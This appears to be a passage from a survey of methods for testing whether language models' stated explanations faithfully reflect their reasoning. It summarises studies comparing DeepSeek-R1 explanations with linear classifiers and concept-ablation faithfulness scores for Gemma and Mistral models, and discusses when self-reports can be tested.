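Another way to assess a model's explanation is to compare it with evidence from a transparent classifier. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 label more than 100,000 texts and explain each label, and also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. In these classifiers, a word's contribution to a class is its TF-IDF value in the text multiplied by its weight for that class. Positive contributions support the class and negative ones contradict it.

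For each text, Patil took up to five of the strongest words of each kind and measured the share that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. These are the averages for logistic regression.

| Dataset | Supporting words: label right | Supporting words: label wrong | Contradicting words: label right | Contradicting words: label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
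| News topics | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.277 | 0.212 | 0.130 | 0.198 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones. Patil concludes that the explanations are related to predictive evidence in the text, but states that this does not measure whether they reflect DeepSeek-R1's own process faithfully.

That caution is necessary because the linear classifier shows which words predict the label in the dataset, and another model may reach the label differently. If "superb" has a large weight in the linear classifier, an explanation that mentions it scores well even if the word had no effect on DeepSeek-R1's prediction.

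The pattern for wrong labels is also ambiguous. Patil defined support relative to the class the linear classifier predicts. When DeepSeek-R1 is wrong and the linear classifier is right, words that favour DeepSeek-R1's answer count as contradicting. A faithful account of the mistake and an invented justification for it would therefore both mention contradicting words.

Patil checked whether the words matter to DeepSeek-R1 by removing them from the news articles. The model's accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without random words and 87.7% without the contradicting words. The supporting words thus made little difference to accuracy. The test did not remove the words that the explanations mentioned.

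### Comparing stated reasons with internal representations

Someone with access to a model's internals can test a stated reason more directly. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, first published in 2025, do this for free-text explanations. For classification, their method works as follows:

1. Another language model lists the concepts that the explanation mentions, choosing from a fixed set.
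2. For each concept, the method averages the classifier's internal states over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not. The result is a direction that represents the concept.
3. It subtracts more and more of this direction from the internal state while the model classifies the text, and measures how the probability of the original label changes.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of mentioned concepts that turn out to be important for the label.

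In the last step, the formula in the main text counts concepts whose removal raises the label's probability. This is presumably a sign error, since removing an important concept should lower the probability.

The table shows average faithfulness when the label was right, followed by the average when it was wrong.

| Model | News topics | Legal clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6%, 65.1% | 58.9%, 40.5% |
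| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0%, 92.3% | 56.0%, 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0%, 72.4% | 53.0%, 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6%, 84.1% | 94.8%, 84.4% |

Explanations of correct labels scored higher in six of the eight comparisons. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. On news, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma scored far higher than the 27-billion one, though the two were almost equally accurate.

The score covers only the concepts an explanation mentions, so an explanation can score 100% and still omit the most important one. A concept's direction may also overlap with the label. Removing "finance" from a business article could weaken the label "business" even if the model had relied on something else. Eftekharizadeh found a similar problem in one model, where a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect of the real one. The same control would make NeuroFaith's scores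 easier to interpret.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) found that faithfulness measures for free-text explanations can disagree substantially, so the choice of test matters too.

### When a self-report can be tested

A self-report is most useful when it names something specific that a user can remove. As with a trained selector's rationale, two queries can test the quoted words for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and the user needs a full search only if the words fail. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) takes a similar approach to deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations were only weakly faithful, but using them to guide a more computationally intensive search reduced the computation it needed while preserving the quality of the results.

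Testing only the influences a model names will miss any it omits, so a user should also remove likely ones, such as a score at the end of a review or their own opinion in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that a single extra answer without the suggestion reproduced their influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is slightly inflated because that answer was one of the four used to create the labels.

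Query access is sometimes too limited for such tests:

- A person who receives a single decision letter cannot run the model again.
- A user of a chat service usually cannot remove the system prompt.
- Removing a tool's output halfway through a long task may change every later step, so the two runs no longer differ in just one thing.
- Several sources may matter only in combination. Testing every combination of ten sources takes 1,024 versions of the prompt, each of which may need several runs because the answers vary.

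In these cases, the self-report remains untested unless the model's owner, who can usually rerun it with the information removed, carries out the test.
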